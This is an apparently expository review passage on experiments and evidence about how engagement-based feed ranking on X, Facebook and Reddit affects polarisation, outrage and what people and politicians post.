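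The loop is more useful for explaining why opinions didn't move back, but the evidence is less direct because nobody in the experiment switched the ranked feed on and then off again. The people who switched it off were already using it when the study began, and no one had recorded their opinions before they first used it. Their opinions are consistent with an earlier shift. In the table, people who had used the ranked feed for only seven weeks ended up with opinions close to those of people who had used it all along. But the two groups also differed in age and education, so their opinions might have differed anyway.

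Opinions could also last without the influence of followed accounts. Someone convinced by a month of posts that the Trump investigations were political may still believe it after the posts stop. The difference could also come from the users themselves. Those on the chronological feed had deliberately turned off X's default, and may have been unusually responsive to what they saw. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics and found the same result, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

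A further experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could turn the ranked feed on for seven weeks, return everyone to the chronological feed, and hide the newly followed accounts from a random half of users. If opinions moved back only in that half, it would mean the followed accounts had kept opinions from moving back in the other half.

### Whether the loop explains Meta's null results

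Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism helps to explain why Guess's team found no effect. Facebook users had spent years choosing friends, groups and Pages with the help of a ranked feed, and the chronological feed still drew on those choices. The result of turning off the ranked feed on X matches the result at Meta.

Affective polarisation needs no such explanation, though, because turning on X's ranked feed did not change it either, so there was no effect to persist. The loop could matter for opinions about particular policies and events, which X's ranked feed did change.

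The Meta experiment on like-minded sources is some evidence against the idea that followed accounts keep people's opinions from changing. It demoted posts from like-minded friends, groups and Pages, which are largely the accounts that should matter if the idea is right, and attitudes did not change. However, it removed only about a third of that exposure, and the eight attitudes it measured may have been harder to change than an opinion about a current news story.

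Deactivating an account removes followed accounts from view. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, researchers had some users deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote. The effects on affective and issue polarisation were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced reported votes for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 Facebook deactivation experiment did reduce polarisation. Together, these results neither confirm nor rule out the loop at Meta.

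A simpler explanation is that the platforms differed. X's ranking in 2023 favoured conservative posts, and it favoured activists over news organisations, while Facebook's ranking in late 2020 followed emergency rules meant to favour reliable news. To find out whether Facebook's ordinary ranking changes opinions, researchers would have to turn it on for people who had not been using it, and Facebook has few such users.

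### What readers wanted to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about their preferences. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users weren't told to change their feeds. They saw all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

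Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose. Those tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. These results show the mismatch between ranked feeds and stated values described earlier more precisely, because people were judging individual posts.

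Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, which were happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The team had expected the ranked tweets to increase happiness but reduce the other three.

These answers were immediate reactions to single tweets. Someone can feel worse about Republicans just after reading an angry post without disliking them more a month later, which may be why seven weeks of X's ranked feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

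Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the collected tweets that the user said they valued most. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked feed, but may have been more one-sided and reinforced views that users already held.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once, but researchers can test a narrower change with a browser extension that reorders a platform's feed before the user sees it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of position alone by showing 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%, but did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was.

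Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder hostile political posts on X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of participants' feeds before the reordering.

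The 1,256 participants kept their normal feeds for three days and then joined one of two week-long experiments. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of its participants, which cut their exposure to them by 91%. The other added hostile posts that matched participants' politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Piccardi and colleagues then asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

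| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, in surveys within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, in surveys within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in surveys within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All four outcomes are feelings. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. The effect on warmth towards the other party persisted the day after the experiment ended, but nobody checked later. Piccardi and colleagues compare it with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The comparison conveys the effect's size, but could mislead readers into thinking a week of reordered feeds had reversed three years of lasting change.

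A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91% cut. Each post the team added may have had a stronger effect than each one it removed, because the added posts matched the reader's politics and appeared in random positions instead of far down the feed. The estimates are also imprecise. After the experiment, the increase in warmth from seeing fewer hostile posts could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

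The team found no significant effect on engagement and suggests that platforms could adopt such a change at little commercial cost, but the data are too noisy to establish that. With fewer hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% and reshared 0.46% instead of 0.74%. A real fall of a sixth in likes would matter to a company, and the experiment was too small to rule one out.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

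In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes for much longer. They held a competition for alternative rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five rankings, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people.

- "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
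- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced some political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
- "Add News" inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

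On average, the five new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Only two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects individually, "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042).

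Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's participants became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. In the longer experiment, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. This was partly because they became cooler towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees. Someone who wants people to like their opponents more would count only that rise as progress.

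The result is also fairly fragile. It was significant at the 5% level, but the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and testing that many makes a chance finding more likely. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey. In surveys within the feed, warmth towards the other party did not change significantly, although few people answered them. Still, all five estimates were in the same direction, and a small effect that lasts for months may matter more than a larger one measured after a week.

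The new rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Even Add News did not measurably improve news knowledge. People became slightly more trusting of others in general, by 1.7 points out of 100.

The effects on engagement were small and differed between platforms. On average, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X had already found the most engaging ranking, any change by an outsider should have reduced the time people spent there, so its ranking apparently had room to improve even by the company's own standard. However, the figures cover only use on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

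Users' experience got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, been affected negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. A combined score of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Those rankings may have replaced posts that people valued, or the news may have upset them. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking did not significantly worsen users' experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

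### What comparing individuals leaves out

All the feed experiments here compared individuals who used the same platform at the same time, so they can detect only effects that differ between them. Suppose, hypothetically, that ranking makes politicians and newspapers more hostile in public, which makes everyone five degrees colder towards the other party, and that seeing a ranked feed makes a person one degree colder still. An experiment that gives some people a chronological feed will find an effect of one degree, because the public hostility affects both groups equally. If the platform ended ranking for everyone, the eventual change could be six degrees.

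In Guess's experiment, the ranking also had some influence on people with chronological feeds, through their friends. These people still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, and those friends may have reshared something only because the ranking had shown it to them.

The recommender can also change in response to an experiment. The browser extensions reordered posts, but the platforms could still learn from participants' clicks and start supplying different posts. The results of Stray and colleagues would include that change for each participant. Like the small platform tests described earlier, they would not show what happens when the recommender is retrained on data from all users under the new ranking.

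Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation by more than their experiment did, because less polarised users would share less polarising material and creators would have reason to make posts the new ranking favours. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate compassion or balance well enough to fool a classifier, which would reduce the benefit. An experiment that changed the feeds of whole regions or groups of friends at once would capture more of these effects, although national politicians would still be posting for the whole country.

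## What people who post learn from the ranking

A ranking can change what people post as well as what they see, but experiments on individual viewers mostly don't detect the effect on posting. In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking for the whole platform at once, and documents leaked three years later include complaints from people who said the new ranking had changed what they made.

### Points for comments and reshares

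In late 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than they used to. Rachel Metz of CNN Business, which viewed internal documents about the decline, reports that the company quickly drew up a plan that December to rank the News Feed, its main feed, by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publicly said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, according to Hot Air's *Facebook tried to make its platform a happier place* (2021). The two motives are compatible, since the company could have believed that more conversation was good for both its users and its business.

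MSI was a weighted sum, much like X's score. The leaked documents describe a point system in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment or reshare was worth 30. The score also depended on the relationship between the people involved.

The system gave one point for a like and 30 for a long comment, whether the comment was kind or furious, so a post could score well because people objected to it. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people who see a holiday photo, 100 like it and one writes a long comment. Out of every 1,000 who see a post about immigration, 20 like it and ten write long comments, most of them angry. The photo scores 130 points and the immigration post 320. If only likes counted, the photo would score five times as high.

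Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in 2018. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People Are Guilty of Saying", which drew about 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

Each reshare also puts a post in front of new people, who can comment on it or reshare it again. In internal memos reported by the Wall Street Journal (2021), Facebook's researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". They concluded that giving reshared material so much weight had made the angry voices louder.

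### What publishers and parties told Facebook

These memos, which former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, are good evidence of what the company's staff believed. A team of data scientists wrote that the approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on political posts and news, according to the Wall Street Journal. But the staff's evidence that posters had changed their output came largely from the posters themselves.

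According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, BuzzFeed's Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content", and that junk science, gross pictures and disturbing news went viral after Facebook changed its News Feed. BuzzFeed had built its business on going viral on Facebook, so it had an interest in complaining about any change that hurt its reach.

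Facebook's researchers recorded in a 2019 internal report that political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India had made similar complaints, saying the change had "forced them to skew negative". Some European parties told the company they had also shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. If so, the ranking affected the policies voters could choose from as well as the tone of political posts.

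The most detailed account comes from Poland, where parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a *Washington Post* story in *Stars and Stripes* (2021). One party's social media team estimated that it had increased negative posts from half of its output to 80% in response to the new ranking.

This testimony is valuable because a party knows better than anyone why it changed its posts, but a party can also conveniently blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Facebook's researchers wrote their report in April 2019, a month before the European elections, when parties would probably have become more negative anyway. The 80% figure is one team's estimate, and nobody seems to have checked it against the party's posts.

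Outside researchers found that the Facebook pages of local Republican parties in the United States began to do better than Democratic ones towards the end of 2018, even though the Democratic parties posted more often, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. One of the researchers, Kevin Reuning, cautioned that they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. The timing also makes the shift harder to attribute to the new ranking, because it came most of a year after Facebook announced the change and around the time of the midterm elections. The finding is about how people responded to the pages and does not show that either party changed what it wrote.

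Facebook defended the change, saying the goal was to improve people's experience by "prioritizing posts that inspire interactions", as Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the ranking was not to blame for the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before such platforms, according to the News Media Alliance, a publishers' lobby group. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the parties' claim that their own posts had changed since 2018. Zuckerberg also resisted some of the fixes his staff proposed because he worried they would reduce engagement, which suggests the company took the problem more seriously in private.

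### Outrage and likes

Parties and publishers employ people to study which posts do well, and ordinary users may learn much the same thing from the likes they get. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether people express more moral outrage after their earlier outrage received likes and shares.

Researchers trained a classifier to recognise outrage, which they defined as a feeling such as anger or disgust at a moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The others, who were generally less political, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

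When the likes and shares for a person's outrage doubled, they expressed 2 to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. For someone who writes two outraged tweets a day, that is about one extra outraged tweet over 20 such days. The estimate adjusts for the person's number of tweets, follower count and outrage in the previous week. The effect was smaller among people who had been on Twitter longer, who may have already learned what their followers reward.

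People also seemed to learn from what others posted. Those in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and their outrage depended less on likes. Brady and colleagues suggest that people who can see from their feeds that outrage is normal have less need to discover it by trial and error. But outraged people may also choose to follow extreme accounts, and the records can't distinguish this from learning.

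A scandal that grows over two days could also produce part of the main result, because it would increase the likes for outrage on the first day and the amount of outrage on the second, even if nobody learned anything. The team got similar results after controlling for events that affected everyone on a given day, but a scandal that mattered to only some users could still have contributed.

Two experiments, each with 120 people, avoided this problem. Participants scrolled through a simulated Twitter feed, then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to "post", and saw how many likes each choice got. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and people chose them more often as the session went on. In the second, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those instead. This suggests that users of a platform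 could learn restraint if restrained posts earned more likes.

The experiments show that people can learn from likes, but not how much people care about likes in real life, because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect as many as possible. Brady and colleagues also stress that they measured the expression of outrage rather than the emotion. A person can learn to sound angrier without being angrier, which would change their behaviour and the supply of angry posts but not necessarily what they value.

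### A model of when people post

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, studied timing instead of content. They adapted a model of how quickly laboratory animals press a lever for food. In the model, a person has an expected number of likes per day and revises it after every post by a fraction α of the gap between what they got and what they expected:

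new expectation = old expectation + α × gap

The gap is the number of likes, minus a penalty for effort, minus the likes the person expected for the time they waited. The penalty is larger when posts come close together.

In an invented example, someone expects 20 likes a day, posts after one day and gets 55 likes. If the effort of posting counts as 5 likes, the gap is 55 − 5 − 20, or 30. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the expectation rises from 20 to 23. The person now expects to miss more likes with each day of silence, so the model tends to predict a shorter wait before the next post. If the post had got only 15 likes, the gap would have been −10 and the expectation would have fallen to 19.

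Lindström and colleagues fitted the learning model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, about gardening, men's fashion and women's fashion. It described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model without learning did. Instagram users waited about 18% less time (roughly eight hours) between posts when their expected rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. Forum threads generally appear in chronological order, so this kind of learning doesn't seem to need a ranking algorithm.

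The team also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post humorous images as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, regardless of its content. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. This is clear evidence that likes affect how often people post, but it can't show whether likes also affect what people post.

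Likes may matter less for the people who post most. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) added habit to a model similar to Lindström and colleagues' and fitted it to the records of 2,696 Twitter users. It described their posting better than Lindström and colleagues' model did. More frequent posters relied somewhat more on habit and were less likely to change how often they posted after getting fewer likes than expected. A new ranking might therefore take longer to change how often the heaviest posters post than how often occasional posters do.

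Likes are also an unreliable guide to what made a post succeed. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a 2016 study in which the best model explained at most half of the variation in retweets and did hardly better than a model that ignored the tweets' content. Someone whose angry post goes viral by luck may conclude that anger works. A political party or publisher with thousands of posts can average out much of the luck, so its claim to have learned what Facebook rewarded is more believable than the same claim from a person with one viral post.

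### Incivility in Congress

Politicians post often and have strong reasons to watch the response. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress with software that estimates the probability, from 0 to 100, that a reader would find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019, an increase of 23%, though most tweets were still fairly polite. A sample of tweets by the American public was ruder throughout, and its average rose from 21.1 to 27.0.

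About 70% of the increase in rudeness among members of Congress remained when the researchers compared each member's tweets with their own earlier ones. The rest could reflect ruder members replacing more polite ones, and could also come partly from a limit on the data, since Twitter supplied only about the latest 3,240 tweets from each account.

The study estimates that a tweet with the maximum score for incivility would get ten times as many retweets and eight times as many likes as one with the minimum score. Few tweets score near the maximum, but the same estimates imply that a tweet scoring 45, such as one accusing an opponent of having the worst attendance in his state's delegation, would get about 2.4 times as many retweets as one scoring 7.

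Frimer and colleagues tested whether politicians learn from the response to their tweets. They took each politician's latest 50 tweets and measured how strongly likes and retweets rose with incivility. For both measures, when the link was stronger, the politician's next 50 tweets tended to be ruder, even after accounting for how rude the previous 50 had been. This sequence fits learning, but a continuing political fight could also make rude tweets popular first and more common later. Part of the rise in incivility, for example, came from tweets about Donald Trump.

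Incivility did not rise in floor speeches in Congress or in presidential debates, where speakers don't get likes, so a general decline in politicians' manners is a less likely explanation. The comparison isn't perfect, because speakers in Congress have to follow rules of debate and face the people they insult.

The number of likes can also mislead politicians about what people think. Suppose 1,000 people see a polite tweet and 50 of them like it, while 20,000 people see a rude one and 400 like it. The rude tweet has eight times as many likes, but only 2% of its readers liked it, compared with 5% for the polite one. A politician who compares the totals makes the same mistake as the recommender in the earlier two-topic example, which counted watches without adjusting for how often it had shown each topic.

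Frimer and colleagues found that rude tweets had fewer likes per retweet, and that panels of people outside Twitter tended to disapprove of the tweets with the most likes. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* reports a similar mismatch in 6,135 tweets by senators about the other party. Dismissive tweets got more likes and retweets than constructive ones, but the broader public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. Politicians may therefore be learning to please the people most likely to like or retweet their posts, at the expense of the voters they need.

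### Ranking as a selection environment

David Clementson, who studies political communication at the University of Georgia, draws these ideas together in a commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026). Clementson argues that engagement ranking acts as a "selection environment". The ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. This could explain how experiments can find little or mixed evidence of persuasion while the ranking still does serious harm.

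Invented numbers show how that is possible. Suppose 10% of political posts are hostile, and the ranking leads posters to increase that share by 2% of its current value each month. After three months it is 10.6%, which hardly anyone would notice. After five years it is about 33%. A three-month experiment on viewers would miss this growth because it would reach the treatment and control groups equally.

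The mix of posts can also change without anyone learning anything, because some people stop posting. Suppose there are 50 calm posters and 50 angry ones, and none of them ever changes style. If the ranking gives the calm ones so little attention that 3% of them quit each month, compared with 1% of the angry ones, about 24 calm posters and 39 angry ones remain after two years, and the angry share has risen from 50% to 62%. Similarly, posts from Congress would become ruder if rude politicians replaced polite ones, though that selection depends on voters as well as Twitter.

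Clementson's argument is plausible, but it shows only that the effects on supply could be large even if the effects on viewers are small. Steady growth of 2% a month is also a strong assumption. Brady and colleagues found that people respond less to likes as they gain experience, so the increase might level off long before five years. Audiences could also tire of outrage, as they do of songs.

### Separating ranking from taste and news

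Ranking may amplify the reward for divisive posts, but some of that reward comes from audiences and would exist without any ranking. In 2009, seven years before Twitter introduced its ranked feed, the rudest tweets from Congress got about twice as many retweets as the most polite ones. On Mastodon, a social network that doesn't rank posts by engagement, links to low-quality news sources got more engagement per post than links to better ones, according to a study that PsyPost describes. People shared the better sources much more often in total, however.

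By 2019, the retweet advantage of the rudest tweets by members of Congress had grown to nearly 15-fold. The ranked feed arrived in 2016, the same year Trump won the presidency, so a graph of incivility over time can't separate these two possible causes.

Comparing the same posters across outlets would be more informative. If Polish parties became more negative on Facebook in 2018 but stayed the same on Twitter and in their press releases, the new ranking would be the most likely cause. If they became more negative everywhere, the upcoming elections would be a better explanation. Parties that reuse their Facebook posts elsewhere would make the comparison less reliable, so researchers would have to use material written for each outlet.

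Another approach uses discontinuities in the ranking code. Alex Moehring found one in the code that orders posts in Reddit's politics community and used it to isolate the effect of a post's rank. Two posts of nearly equal merit can fall on opposite sides of the discontinuity, so a difference in the response they get is probably due to their positions. Moehring studied how ranking affects the quality of what users engage with. Researchers could use the same method to study what people post, by checking whether users whose posts ranked higher by chance went on to post more of the same kind.

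Other researchers have changed the reward directly. In "How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?" (2022), Burtch, He and colleagues gave anonymous awards to the posts of 905 randomly chosen Reddit users. Recipients then posted more often and at greater length, and their new posts were more similar to their earlier ones. The effects on how much people posted were strongest among newcomers. This is probably the closest a field experiment has come to showing that rewards affect content, although an award from a stranger differs from a larger audience.

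In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) propose rewarding people for accuracy. They report that adding an incentive to share accurate information reduced misinformation while maintaining engagement. Like Brady and colleagues' second experiment, this result suggests that people adapt to whatever a platform rewards. The research mostly concerns what people choose to pass on, so professional creators, who have money at stake, might respond differently.

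Studies of what a ranking promotes can show that people have an incentive to post certain content, but not that they respond to it. For example, one study found that X's algorithm prioritises "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that this disproportionately affects Democrats (reported by Bonk, 2026, in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). To find out whether people on X write more ragebait as a result, researchers would have to compare the same people's posts before and after a change in the ranking.

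In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji in its ranking to zero. According to Merrill and Oremus's "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'" (*Washington Post*, 2021), the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. An immediate drop would come from a change in which existing posts the ranking showed. If publishers and parties had learned to provoke anger because it got their posts shown to more people, the drop should have deepened over the following months as they found that this no longer worked. Facebook could check this in its records by counting what each page posted, whether or not anyone saw it.
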